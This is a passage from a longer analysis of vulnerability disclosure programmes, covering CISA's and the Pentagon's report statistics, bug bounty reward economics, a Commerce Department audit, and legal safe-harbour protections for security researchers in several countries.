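| Valid | 1,330 | 1,094 | −18% | 82% |
| Fixed | 1,119 | 872 | −22% | 78% |
| Critical | 192 | 250 | +30% | 130% |
| Valid share | 33% | 15% | −17 points | |

CISA seems to have calculated the published increases as growth in the running total. Bugcrowd describes an 82% increase in valid reports over 2022, yet the number fell from 1,330 to 1,094. Part of the confusion is that the first column covers almost a year and a half. By the end of 2022 the platform had collected 1,330 valid reports, and the 1,094 from 2023 added 82% to that number. The same calculation gives 78% for fixed flaws (872/1,119) and 130% for critical ones (250/192). All three match the published figures, so an article that presents them as growth from one year to the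 next is probably wrong.

The figure for submissions doesn't fit the pattern. Dividing 7,058 by 4,091 gives 173%, not 132%. The 132% would be right if the platform had received about 5,350 submissions by the end of 2022. Duplicates probably explain the gap. CISA labelled the 4,091 submissions "unique", so the first report's total may have left out about 1,250 duplicates. If the 7,058 for 2023 includes duplicates, the two reports' shares of valid submissions have different denominators. With duplicates included, the share through 2022 would be 1,330/5,350, or 25%.

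The valid share would then have fallen to about 15% from 25%, not from 33%. This assumes that CISA calculated all four percentages in the same way. Without that assumption, duplicates could explain the whole fall from 33% only if they made up more than half of the submissions in 2023.

Some of the fall in the valid share may come from the finders. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the platform had 3,246 registered researchers by the end of 2023, more than 1,700 of whom had joined that year. CISA (2024) describes its researchers as a mixture of professionals and novices who want to develop their skills, so the newcomers probably included many novices. The agencies' systems may also have changed. Agencies had fixed more than a thousand flaws, including the easiest to find, so even a skilled researcher would have made fewer valid reports per attempt. A low valid share can therefore be a sign of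 success, and these totals aren't enough to distinguish that from a decline in the finders' skill.

Although the valid share of submissions fell, critical flaws rose from 14% of valid reports in the first period to 23% in 2023. As a share of all submissions, using the reconstructed total of 5,350, they stayed almost level, at 3.6% and 3.5%. The fall in the valid share therefore came from less serious reports. An agency that cares mostly about the worst flaws would have less reason to complain about 2023 than that fall suggests.

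Agencies seem to have received about twice as many reports, and about three times as many valid ones, in the quarter after joining as in an ordinary quarter. In the quarter after joining, they averaged 70 reports each, of which 16 were valid. The 7,058 submissions to 51 agencies in 2023 average about 35 per agency per quarter, of which about 5 were valid. The comparison is rough because 11 agency programmes joined during 2023, though assuming that they were on the platform for half the year raises the 2023 averages only to 39 and 6. Later joiners may also have been smaller.

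The ordinary quarter is the better guide to what a vendor should expect in the long run. Reports still rose sharply, from 3 before joining to 35, and valid reports rose from 1 to 5. About 14% of the additional reports were valid, instead of 22%, which means six additional invalid reports for each additional valid one.

### Agencies on the platform and agencies off it

According to Bugcrowd, participating agencies received an average of 155 more reports than other agencies in 2023. By the last quarter of that year, 90% of all reports to civilian agencies came through the platform.

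The reported gap of 155 is hard to interpret. Bugcrowd doesn't give the two averages behind it, and 7,058 submissions divided by 51 agencies is only 138, which is less than the gap itself. CISA may have averaged over fewer agencies, perhaps those that were on the platform all year, or counted reports that participating agencies received by other routes.

Selection is a more serious difficulty, because agencies chose whether to join the platform. A department with hundreds of websites has more flaws to find and more reason to want free triage, so it would probably receive more reports than a small commission even if neither had joined. Agencies already struggling to keep up with reports also had a good reason to join. But participants also included the National Labor Relations Board, which calls itself a small agency.

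The 90% figure is more useful because it is evidence against a government-wide boom in reports. If the last quarter of 2023 was typical of the year, the platform received about 1,760 reports that quarter, and civilian agencies received about 200 through all other routes combined. Reports to agencies outside the platform can't have risen anywhere near twentyfold.

Some of the reports on the platform might otherwise have gone to agencies that weren't on it. One researcher, who goes by gh0st_prathamesh, told CISA that it was easier to have most of the programmes in one place than to visit each organisation separately. Someone who used to go from agency to agency might now test only those on the platform. The gap of 155 would then overstate the government's overall gain. Mosk's data showed a similar shift, with finders moving from one group of vendors to another.

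### What else changed when an agency joined

When an agency joined the platform, it became more visible and at the same time got a standard form, a triage team and access to Bugcrowd's system of ranks and ratings. CISA's averages show the combined effect of these changes.

Visibility probably explains most of the rise in the number of reports. Before joining the platform, most agencies already had a public policy at a standard address, but they received only about three reports a quarter. A better form or faster triage can't attract people who never open the page. The platform added each agency to Bugcrowd's *Secure the Government* list, which finders could check for new targets. The Labor Department's staff said they went from very little activity to "a lot of activity, just by joining". This is weak evidence for visibility in particular, because the comment covers everything that came with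 joining and CISA chose it for a promotional report.

CISA could test whether a public listing brings in more reports, because it lets agencies choose between a listing on the platform and a form embedded only in their own website. It warns them that the embedded form limits traffic from researchers. Both groups get the same triage, so if listed agencies received many more reports, the listing would be the likely cause. The groups might differ in other ways, since an agency worried about receiving too many reports would prefer the embedded form, but CISA could also compare each group with its own earlier quarters. The 2022 report does not separate the two groups.

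The form may have affected the quality of reports more than their number. In its advice on the directive, CISA preferred web forms to email because a form can make certain fields compulsory, so the agency doesn't have to write back for missing details. A finder who already has a Bugcrowd account also has less to do when reporting to a second agency.

CISA paid for the triage of reports sent to participating agencies. In 2023 the platform's staff handled 5,964 submissions that were not found valid, which spared the agencies most of that work. The National Labor Relations Board told CISA that there was "no cost on our side". A private company that made its own channel as visible would have to sort the same proportion of bad reports at its own expense, so the agencies' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the trade would be worthwhile for a company. Triage may also have encouraged people to report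 again, since participating agencies validated submissions two days faster on average than other agencies did.

The effect of recognition is harder to separate from that of visibility. The platform normally pays nothing for a report, but Bugcrowd gives finders a public rank and an accuracy rating, and CISA says those with a strong record become eligible for paid bounties. The Department of Homeland Security invited 726 researchers to a pilot bounty on the platform, and they earned $329,900 for 235 vulnerabilities, or about $1,400 per vulnerability. A finder might report a flaw to the Labor Department for free to earn such an invitation. These incentives make the platform's users different from people who would happen upon a link at the bottom of a company's home page.

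Legal protection is one thing that joining should not have changed much, because any agency with a compliant policy had already promised it.

These results are therefore most relevant to a vendor considering listing an existing policy on a bounty platform. They are a weaker guide to the effect of adding a security.txt file, because that doesn't put the vendor on a list people consult when choosing what to test next.

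### What the agencies gained, and where the platform stands now

CISA reports that agencies had fixed 84% of the valid flaws by the end of 2022, after an average of 38 days. The reports included some flaws that the government's existing scanners had missed and that appeared in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities attackers are known to exploit.

CISA's claims about money are weaker. It wrote that if an attacker had used one of the 1,119 flaws that agencies fixed to cause a full data breach, the government might have spent $4.35 million on the response. That is the average cost of a data breach in a study by IBM and the Ponemon Institute. CISA did not estimate how likely any of the flaws was to lead to a breach, so the figure isn't a measured saving. Press reports presented the following year's figure, $4.45 million, as one.

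Figures after 2023 are less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA's 2024 Review Highlights Major Efforts in Cybersecurity Industry Collaboration* lists more than 861 vulnerabilities fixed in 2024 but doesn't connect them to the platform. If they came through it, the number of fixes levelled off after 2023, when it was 872.

In January 2026 the General Services Administration's *Notice of Intent to Solicit and Award a Sole-Source Modification* (2026) announced a plan to extend EnDyna's contract for the VDP Platform without competition, because the agency believed no other firm could take over without a break in service. The extension would give the government time to hold a competition for the next contract. The notice was not binding. In September 2026 CISA launched VINCE-NT, which French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, describes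 as the replacement for a system that CERT/CC had hosted since 2020. VINCE-NT is for coordinating disclosure among researchers, suppliers and others, while the VDP Platform takes reports about the agencies' own systems.

### A public policy with gaps at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department published its policy on time, in March 2021, which would count as a success if the measure were the number of policies published. It hired a contractor in 2022 to run the programme. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) examined how the programme worked in practice. It doesn't name the contractor, so its findings may not be about CISA's platform.

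The policy allowed testing on a list of 64 websites. When the auditors made their own inventory, they found another 22 that the department owned or operated, although it disputed 6 of them. They also found more than 500 internet addresses without websites, which belonged to things such as network equipment. Nobody had updated the list since 2022, the year of the directive's deadline for covering every system.

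The auditors then used publicly available tools to test the systems that the policy left out. They found potential vulnerabilities on 18 of the 22 websites, and flaws an attacker could exploit on 6 unlisted sites or addresses. They also found a password to one of the department's internal systems on a public website run by another company. An outsider who found the same password might not have reported it, because the policy gave no protection for research on other companies' services. Making the policy more visible would not have helped, because more people would only have learned that these systems were off limits.

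The contractor's reporting page also banned automated scanners, which many researchers use to look for flaws. Commerce was one of only 3 agencies with such a ban, out of the 24 large agencies that the auditors checked. Officials said they hadn't known about the ban and removed it at once. Such a ban may keep out some worthless scanner output, but nobody at the department had weighed that benefit against the flaws that might go unreported.

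Reports that got through did not always lead to a complete repair. The auditors tried to reproduce 71 flaws that the department had marked as resolved, and succeeded with 14 (20%). Five were still present where the finder had reported them, although the contractor had checked the fixes. The other nine were present elsewhere on the same website. The contractor and the most affected part of the department said they had deliberately fixed only the reported locations.

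The department's deadline for fixing a flaw was 15 days if it was critical, 30 if it was high-impact and 60 if it was medium. In 2024 it missed the deadline for 7 of 25 reports. It missed a larger share for critical and high-impact flaws (3 of 5) than for medium ones (4 of 20), but this doesn't show that staff worked on the serious flaws more slowly, because there were only five of them and their deadlines were shorter. One critical flaw stayed open for 62 days, about four times the limit. The average time to a fix fell from more than 100 days in early 2023 to 25 days by the end of 2024.

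The department accepted the recommendations but objected to the suggestion that it had ignored the directive. It had used CISA's own template, in which agencies list their domains and declare any unlisted service off limits. Several other departments use the same format. The objection is partly fair, because the template makes a short list look normal. CISA had also told agencies that they could not authorise tests on a supplier's systems without the supplier's consent, which supports the department's position on some of the disputed websites. But the directive required full coverage by September 2022, and CISA encouraged agencies in a footnote to name broad categories, such as "all internet-accessible online services", instead of individual systems. That wording would have covered the 16 undisputed websites and the department's own unlisted addresses without anyone having to update a list.

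## How report numbers change with scope, rewards and time

Agencies on CISA's platform received about twice as many reports in the quarter after they joined as in an ordinary quarter. Other channels also often get a rush of reports at first, followed by a slowdown. A vendor can't tell from the slowdown alone whether its systems have become safer, the remaining flaws are harder to find, or finders have gone elsewhere. The longest relevant government record comes from the Pentagon, which has taken reports from outsiders since 2016.

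### Why a launch surge fades

When a channel opens, some finders already know of flaws that they had nowhere to report. They can report these in the first few weeks, but only once. After that, finders have to search for new flaws, and they find the easy ones first.

Suppose the ticket-software vendor's products contain 100 flaws that outsiders could find. Forty are easy, and each month outsiders find half of the easy ones that remain. Sixty are hard, and each month outsiders find 5% of the hard ones that remain. If finders report everything and the vendor adds no new flaws, the monthly numbers look like this:

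| Month | Easy flaws reported | Hard flaws reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

By the end of the year, valid reports have fallen by more than 90%, but 32 of the 100 flaws remain, all of them hard to find. The drop in reports therefore doesn't prove that the vendor's product is safe.

Mistaken reports don't run out in the same way. If this vendor also gets 20 of them every month, the valid share of its reports falls from 53% in the first month to about 8% in the twelfth, even though the finders are just as careful. In practice the decline is slower, because developers keep adding code, some of which contains new flaws.

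Newer programmes also draw finders away. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries peaked around the launch and then fell roughly according to a power law, where t is the time since launch:

discoveries per month ∝ t^(−0.4)

On this curve, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth month as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. The running total grows as t^0.6, so doubling a programme's age raises the total by only about half.

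Maillart and colleagues argue that vendors can't keep finders interested by paying more, because the chance of finding another bug falls too fast. For example, if the chance halves after every discovery, the reward has to double each time to keep the expected payment level, so a bounty that starts at $1,000 would have to exceed $1 million after ten discoveries. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* compares the finder's position to the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a bet whose biggest prizes are so unlikely that few people would pay much to play. It makes more sense for finders to move to a programme that has just opened, where the easy flaws are still available. Vendors want as many finders as possible, since different people notice different bugs, but a larger crowd leaves each finder with more rivals for the same ones.

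The Pentagon's pilot for defence contractors shows how quickly reports can drop. It began in April 2021 with 14 companies and ran for a year. One company told the organisers that the first influx of finders and their tools had strained its systems and exposed some configuration problems. The pilot received 944 reports in its first nine months, or about 105 a month. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DIB-VDP Pilot Annual Report* (2021) gives a final total of 1,019, so only 75 reports arrived in the last three months, or 25 a month. Reports fell even though the number of companies had grown to about 40. Of the 1,019 reports, 403 (40%) were actionable, the Pentagon's term for reports that require someone to fix something.

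The permanent programme that followed the pilot receives reports at an even lower rate. It had received 1,054 reports by April 2026, including only 8 that month, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DIB VDP MyteByte Apr2026* (2026).

### Ten years of reports to the Pentagon

In 2016 the Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, a 24-day contest that paid outsiders for vulnerabilities they found in some of its public websites. They found nearly 140 distinct vulnerabilities and earned about $100,000 in total, or roughly $700 per vulnerability. The Record's *How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure* explains that the department had no way to receive reports about new flaws after the contest. In November 2016 it opened a permanent programme, which its Cyber Crime Center runs through HackerOne. The programme pays no money, but finders get public recognition, such as a researcher-of-the-month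 award, and build a reputation on HackerOne.

No single document gives the DoD program's submissions for every year, but most of the yearly figures can be worked out from published totals. The security company Sophos reported 4,013 submissions for 2019 and 12,489 from the launch to the end of that year. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Annual Report* (2021) gives a total of 37,199 by the end of 2021, including 11,749 that year, which leaves about 12,960 for 2020. SC Media's *Vulnerability reports to DoD reach 50K* gives 7,349 for 2022. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Annual Report* (2025) gives 4,456 for 2025 and a running total of 58,436, which leaves about 9,430 for 2023 and 2024 combined.

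| Period | Reports | Average per month | Actionable | Actionable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 to 2018 | 8,476 | 335 | – | – |
| 2019 | 4,013 | 334 | 2,836 | 71% |
| 2020 | about 12,960 | 1,080 | – | – |
| 2021 | 11,749 | 979 | 5,585 | 48% |
| 2022 | 7,349 | 612 | about 3,730 | 51% |
| 2023 and 2024 | about 9,430 | 393 | – | – |
| 2025 | 4,456 | 371 | about 1,930 | 43% |

The first three years don't follow Maillart and colleagues' curve. It predicts that the monthly average in 2019 would be a little over half the earlier average, but the two are almost identical. Reports may have surged in the first weeks, but these totals wouldn't show it. The Pentagon also has far more websites than a typical company, so the easy flaws would take longer to run out, and HackerOne was attracting new users throughout.

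The number of reports can also rise without any change in the channel when someone discovers a weakness in a product that the department uses. In August 2019, two days after the hacker conference DEFCON, the programme received 129 separate critical reports about one brand of remote-access software. In 2021 it received more than 450 reports of one kind of flaw connected with the internet company Akamai.

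### The wider scope and the pandemic

In January 2021 the department extended its policy from public websites to all its publicly accessible systems, including mobile devices, industrial controls and internet-connected equipment. Melissa Vice, the programme's director, told The Record that the number of "units" open to testing went from 2,400 to about 24 million overnight. When officials announced the change that spring, ITPro's *Defense Dept. expands vulnerability disclosure program to all publicly accessible defense systems* reported that experts expected a massive increase in reports.

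Most of the increase came before the policy changed. Reports more than tripled in 2020, then fell by about 9% in 2021. The programme's annual report attributes the 2021 average of 979 reports a month to the wider scope, but the 2020 average was higher. Only 525 of the 11,749 reports in 2021, or 4.5%, fell into the new categories of systems.

The monthly counts are consistent with a small effect. They average about 1,120 from January to May 2021 and about 1,250 in June and July, after the public announcement. But the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes July 2021* (2021), a monthly newsletter, says that one finder sent more than 90 reports that July, so a few very active people could account for much of the difference. From August to December, the counts in the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes December 2021* (2021) average about 730. The wider scope may have kept the counts from falling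 further, and some of the reports in the new categories may have been unusually important. But the wider scope did not increase reports in proportion to the number of systems that finders could test.

Several things could explain this. Many of the new systems are probably identical devices behind the same defences, so 24 million units don't have 10,000 times as many distinct flaws as 2,400. People who test websites may not know how to test industrial controls. Finders can also have permission to test a system without knowing where it is.

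Vice attributes much of the surge to the pandemic, when people who enjoy hacking were stuck at home. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits the wider scope. Reports jumped in 2020, stayed high in 2021 and then fell almost to the 2019 level as restrictions ended. But the annual totals can't separate the effect of the pandemic from that of other changes in those years, such as the growth of HackerOne. Comparing monthly report numbers for the Pentagon and other established programmes on HackerOne would help show whether the cause was specific to the Pentagon. If reports to all of them rose together in spring 2020, a common cause such as the pandemic would be likely.

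The pandemic alone also doesn't explain the fall in actionable reports. If people had searched more for two years and then gone back to their old habits, the number should have returned to about 2,800 a year. In 2025 it was about 1,930, a third lower than in 2019, although finders could test far more systems. Finders may have run out of easy flaws, the department's security may have improved, or its staff may have become stricter about what counts as actionable.

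Competition may also have contributed. CISA's platform opened in July 2021, just before the Pentagon's monthly numbers dropped, and offered finders dozens of other government targets. Some finders may have switched to it, as Maillart and colleagues describe happening with newer programmes, but one coincidence in timing is weak evidence of this.

### Conflicting monthly figures

Vice gave The Record monthly averages of 300 reports before the surge, 900 or even 1,200 in fiscal year 2020, and 2,000 in fiscal year 2021. The figures for the first two periods agree with the table, but 2,000 can't be an average. It would make 24,000 reports in the US government's fiscal year 2021, which ran from October 2020 to September 2021. The newsletters' counts for January to September 2021 add up to 10,036 at most, so about 14,000 reports would have had to arrive in the last three months of 2020, more than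 arrived in that whole year. The 2,000 may be the figure for one exceptional month.

Vice also said in 2023 that the number had fallen back to its pre-pandemic level. In 2022 it was still 612 a month, nearly twice the 2019 average, so the statement fits the following two years better.

### The share of reports that led to action

The programme's severity charts are an unreliable source for the actionable share. The chart in the 2021 annual report has a heading for 2020. The July 2021 newsletter labels the largest group "out of scope", while the December one labels it "unactionable". The 2025 annual report shows 4,560 reports at one severity level, which is more than the year's total and probably a misprint for 456. The shares in the table therefore come from counts. For 2025, subtracting the 2,523 unactionable reports from the total leaves about 1,930, or 43%. Adding up the severity levels,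 with the misprint corrected, gives about 45%.

The figure for 2022 may be inaccurate because it is the difference between two running totals, which the centre seems to revise. Between the February and April 2026 newsletters, the running total of actionable reports rose by 1,251, while the total of all reports rose by only 717.

The long-term fall in the share of actionable reports is too large for such revisions to explain. CyberScoop reported that 2,836 of the 4,013 reports in 2019 (71%) led to work on a fix. By 2021 the share was 48%. The programme received 7,736 more reports in 2021 than in 2019, and about 36% of the increase (2,749 reports) was actionable. That is a higher share than CISA's platform achieved, although the Pentagon's "actionable" and CISA's "valid" may not mean quite the same thing.

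Official announcements obscured the decline by giving averages since the launch. In November 2021 the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DoD Vulnerability Program Reaches Five-Year Milestone* put the share of actionable reports at nearly 70%. The centre's year-end totals give 59% since the launch. Good results from the early years kept this average up while fewer than half of the new reports led to action.

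An unactionable report isn't necessarily false. The centre also turns away some reports about software services it can't fix because another company runs them, as well as duplicate reports in the contractor pilot.

Neither the number of reports nor the actionable share has recovered since. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes July 2025* (2025) lists 297 to 510 reports a month for the first seven months of 2025, and its *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026) lists 232 to 409 a month from October 2025 to April 2026. The centre counted 211 actionable reports in July 2025 and 107 in April 2026. Roughly 40–50% of reports were actionable in both months, so the drop came mainly from fewer reports overall.

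### How far higher rewards raise the numbers

The usual measure of how strongly finders respond to money is the elasticity of supply:

elasticity = percentage change in reports ÷ percentage change in reward

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used HackerOne data to estimate how strongly the number of reports responds to rewards. They found a low elasticity, between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose a vendor pays $1,000 each for 100 valid reports a year and then doubles the reward. With an elasticity of 0.15, it would receive 115 reports and pay $230,000 instead of $100,000. The 15 additional reports would cost $130,000, or nearly $8,700 each, because the vendor would also pay more for the 100 it would have received anyway. A low elasticity helps vendors with little money, since they lose few reports by offering modest rewards. It also makes the Pentagon's thousands of unpaid reports less surprising.

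An estimate like this is hard to interpret causally because vendors don't set rewards at random. A company may raise its bounty because reports have dwindled, which would make high rewards appear to go with few reports. It may also raise the bounty when it launches a product with many new flaws, which would have the opposite effect.

Google's reward increase in July 2024 avoids some of these problems because it happened on a known date in a programme whose rates had hardly moved since 2013. The top rewards rose by about 200% and the monthly number of bugs by about 37%, though Wang and colleagues could not show definitively that the higher rewards caused the rise in bugs. If the average payment had risen by as much as the top rewards, the elasticity would be 37/200, or about 0.19, at the upper end of Sridhar and Ng's range. Rewards for lesser bugs rose by less, so the true figure is probably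 higher. Wang and colleagues calculate elasticity from Google's average payment per bug, since the published rewards are only maximums and reviewers adjust them for factors such as report quality.

Higher pay changed the kind of bugs reported more clearly than their number. Google received more reports of high-value bugs, and the number of these reports responded especially strongly to rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest that finders may have reported most of the easy bugs but could still find more of the valuable ones. This fits the depletion explanation. When only hard flaws are left, each may take weeks to find, and a larger reward can make that time worthwhile, but it can't replace the easy flaws that Google has already fixed.

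Some of the gain came from experienced participants who turned to more valuable targets. The number of newcomers did not rise, but a few of them were highly productive. The 957 bugs in the main data came from 487 people, about two each, so a few prolific researchers can noticeably change the total. The productive newcomers may have moved from other companies' programmes, since Google was the only large vendor to raise its rewards in that period. In that case, the effect would shrink if competitors raised their rewards too. The higher rewards don't seem to have drawn people from Google's own unchanged programmes, because few researchers took part in both those and the programme that paid more.

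Six months is also a short time to judge the effect on hard bugs, since extra effort may take months to produce a report. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for a change in the monthly trend as well as a sudden jump.

*The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka et al., 2018) compared the written rules of 111 HackerOne programmes with the programmes' results, and found that those with longer, more detailed rules tended to have resolved more bugs. Clear rules may save finders from wasting time on systems that the vendor doesn't care about. But a vendor may also lengthen its rules in response to reports, adding an exclusion each time someone sends in a trivial problem. And a company with many products needs longer rules and has more places where bugs can occur. Comparing each programme before and after it rewrote its rules would remove the differences in company size, but reports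 could still have prompted the new rules.

### When past reports are public

HackerOne lets vendors publish reports after they have fixed the flaw. *Does Public Disclosure of Vulnerabilities Affect Hacker Participation in Bug Bounty Programs?* (2023) analysed more than 80,000 HackerOne reports and found that publishing past reports was associated with fewer new discoveries and fewer successful finders. One might expect the opposite, because published reports show that the vendor responds and give beginners examples to learn from.

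The researchers used several kinds of regression, including fixed-effect models, which can compare each programme with itself over time and so remove stable differences such as company size. The negative association was stronger for experienced finders than for new ones, and it came mainly from published reports that were valid. The researchers attribute the association to "cognitive fixation". Someone who reads ten reports about a flawed login page tends to look at login pages, where the vendor has already fixed the problems, and may never think to try the invoice system.

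Depletion of easy flaws could produce some of the same pattern. A programme can publish many valid reports only after finders have reported many real flaws, and by then fewer easy ones are left. Fixed effects don't remove this problem, because the stock of flaws changes within a programme over time. Depletion could also explain why valid reports account for the result, since an invalid report uses up no flaw. It is less obvious why depletion would affect experienced finders more, since they should be better at finding the hard flaws that remain.

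Neither explanation supports hiding the reporting channel. An address or a policy tells people where to send a flaw they have already found, whereas an archive of old reports influences where others look for new ones. A vendor can link to its security page from its home page and keep the details of past reports private, or do the reverse. The study measured how successful existing HackerOne users were at finding new flaws, so it doesn't cover people who found a flaw and didn't know whom to tell.

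Publishing past reports has benefits that a count of new discoveries leaves out, since customers learn what was wrong and other vendors can check their own products for the same mistake. To test whether publication reduces new discoveries, a vendor could divide its products into similar pairs, publish the past reports for one randomly chosen product in each pair, and hold back the rest for a year. If fixation is the problem, finders should report fewer new kinds of flaw in the products with published reports. If depletion explains the association, they should report about as many in both groups, because both would start with similar numbers of undiscovered flaws.

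## Legal promises to researchers and whether they bring in reports

With a visible reporting channel, Ana knows where to send her report about the bus receipts, but not whether the recipient will thank her or call the police. She has already opened a stranger's receipt, and her report is written proof of it. Some vendors and governments promise to protect finders who act in good faith. Supporters expect these promises, known as safe harbours, to bring in reports that people would otherwise keep to themselves. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from researchers describing their fears rather than from counts of reports.

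### What a finder risks

Laws against unauthorised access carry prison sentences. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), has no exemption for research. Under Section 202a of the German criminal code, getting past a safeguard to reach data meant for someone else carries up to three years in prison. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive.

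It is hard to say whether Ana broke such a law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that people who may use a computer violate the CFAA only if they enter a part of the system that is off limits to them, not if they misuse information they are allowed to see. The receipts page had no access checks, so Ana's lawyer could argue that no part of it was off limits, and a prosecutor could reply that a stranger's receipt obviously was. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) concludes that the ruling eased researchers' worries without removing them, partly because companies can still sue for breach of contract or for trespass on their equipment.

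Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress aimed the ban at piracy, but software is also a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to someone who unlocks a ticket machine's software to look for flaws. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues note in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that a threat under this law led a Princeton group to withdraw a paper that a conference had already accepted.

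Software licences often forbid reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works), and a website's terms of use may forbid testing. Researchers often can't tell how much legal weight such terms carry, according to an interview study summarised in Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*.

German finders often cite the case of an IT specialist who found a serious flaw in Modern Solution's e-commerce software. He accessed password-protected systems to check the flaw, and the courts treated that access as a crime. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) write in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a German Informatics Society white paper, that companies often thank people who report flaws, but publicity around this one case is enough to stop some finders from contacting vendors directly.

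### Inside a safe-harbour clause

*Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* describes safe harbour as policy language that lets people report security problems without fear of legal consequences, provided they act in good faith as the recipient defines it. A clause for the fictional Farebox Software could read:

An example policy for farebox.example authorises security testing that follows its rules. The operator promises not to sue or file a criminal complaint over such testing, even if researchers bypass technical locks on its software, and waives any licence terms or terms of use that forbid it. Researchers must stop as soon as they see other people's data, keep no copies, disrupt nothing, and give the operator 90 days before they publish.

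The authorisation matters most under unauthorised-access laws, because access with the owner's permission isn't unauthorised. A promise not to sue is weaker on its own, because the testing remains unauthorised and only that company has agreed not to take the finder to court. Many vendors accidentally invite tests on their security page that their licence forbids, and the waiver resolves that contradiction.

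Finders keep the legal protection only if they meet its conditions. Ana probably meets them because she opened one receipt and stopped, but a student who downloaded 10,000 receipts to show how serious the leak was would not. Vague conditions such as "act responsibly" leave finders unsure what is allowed and let the vendor decide afterwards what the conditions meant. Ana also ran her test before she had read any policy. The clause above would still cover her because her test happened to follow its rules, but a clause that required finders to register first would not.

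A vendor can waive only its own rights. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which proposes similar promises for people who test AI models, notes that a company's promise protects researchers from civil but not criminal liability. The promise may still make prosecution less likely, since it is hard to prove unauthorised access when the owner has publicly authorised it. In Germany, prosecutors also need a complaint from the victim or a special public interest to pursue a case under section 202a.

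A vendor's promise also doesn't bind other companies or the people whose data leaked. Ana found the flaw on the bus company's website, so the bus company could still sue her despite Farebox's clause. CERT/CC warns that a finder who sees real medical, educational or other sensitive records may face consequences under privacy laws, whatever the vendor has agreed to. A US nonprofit, the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, helps pay for lawyers for people who end up in legal trouble anyway.

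### Protection from prosecutors and lawmakers

Governments can offer researchers legal protection that applies to more than one company's systems. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges where the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research from the section 1201 exemption, which covers testing that aims to find or fix a flaw, is designed to avoid harm, and produces results used mainly to improve security. It added that looking for flaws in order to extort the owner is not good faith.

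The policy doesn't change the CFAA, so a later administration could withdraw it. It also leaves companies free to sue, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors. Many states have their own version of the CFAA, according to a 2025 lecture at MIT.

The section 1201 exemption is a formal but temporary rule. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, decides for which uses people may bypass technical locks. The current exemption lets people do so for good-faith security research on a device they acquired lawfully, or on a system whose owner has agreed. It does not protect them from a CFAA charge or a breach of contract claim.

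For the next round, the Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions by the deadline of 24 August 2026, according to disclose.io's weekly newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026). Four concern security research. The computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin filed one jointly, and Michael Specter, the Software Freedom Conservancy and the trade group MEMA filed the others. Comments on the petitions were due on 28 September. A renewed exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Renewal would only preserve the present wording, and anyone who wanted a broader exemption had to file a separate petition by the same August deadline, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026).

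Belgium, Portugal and Poland have gone further and written protection for finders into their laws.

| Protection | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's safe-harbour clause | Claims by that vendor | Whatever the policy says |
| US charging policy (2022) | Federal CFAA charges | Good-faith research designed to avoid harm |
| Section 1201 exemption | Claims over bypassed locks | Good-faith research on a lawfully acquired device or with the owner's consent |
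| Polish criminal code (2017) | Certain computer crimes | Sole aim of securing systems, prompt notice to the owner, no damage |
| Belgian law (2023) | Prosecution for the research and the report | No intent to harm, only necessary steps, prompt reports to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, no publication without the centre's consent |
| Portuguese cybercrime law (2025) | Certain computer crimes | Immediate notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, no profit beyond normal pay, no disruptive or deceptive methods |

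All three countries base protection on what people do, so a student qualifies on the same terms as a consultant. They also require a report, so someone who finds a flaw and tells nobody would have trouble claiming protection. This gives people who have already tested a system a reason to come forward. A vendor's clause often lacks this incentive because it may cover everyone who tests within the rules, whether or not they report anything.

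### Reform debates in Germany and Britain

The German justice ministry's 2024 draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches*, started from the premise that criminal law should not deter acts that benefit society. It would no longer have treated access as unauthorised if the access was necessary to find a flaw and the person intended to report the flaw to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office (BSI).

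The draft did not change section 202c, which makes it a crime to prepare for such offences, for example by making or obtaining hacking tools. According to heise online's *The new cybercriminal law*, the reasoning is that preparing for access can't be a crime if the access itself is legal. The article says this may be correct, but that it would have been better to state it in the law, since researchers were already misreading it. heise online's *CCC* reports that the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Germany's best-known hacker association, warned of a "dangerous gray area".

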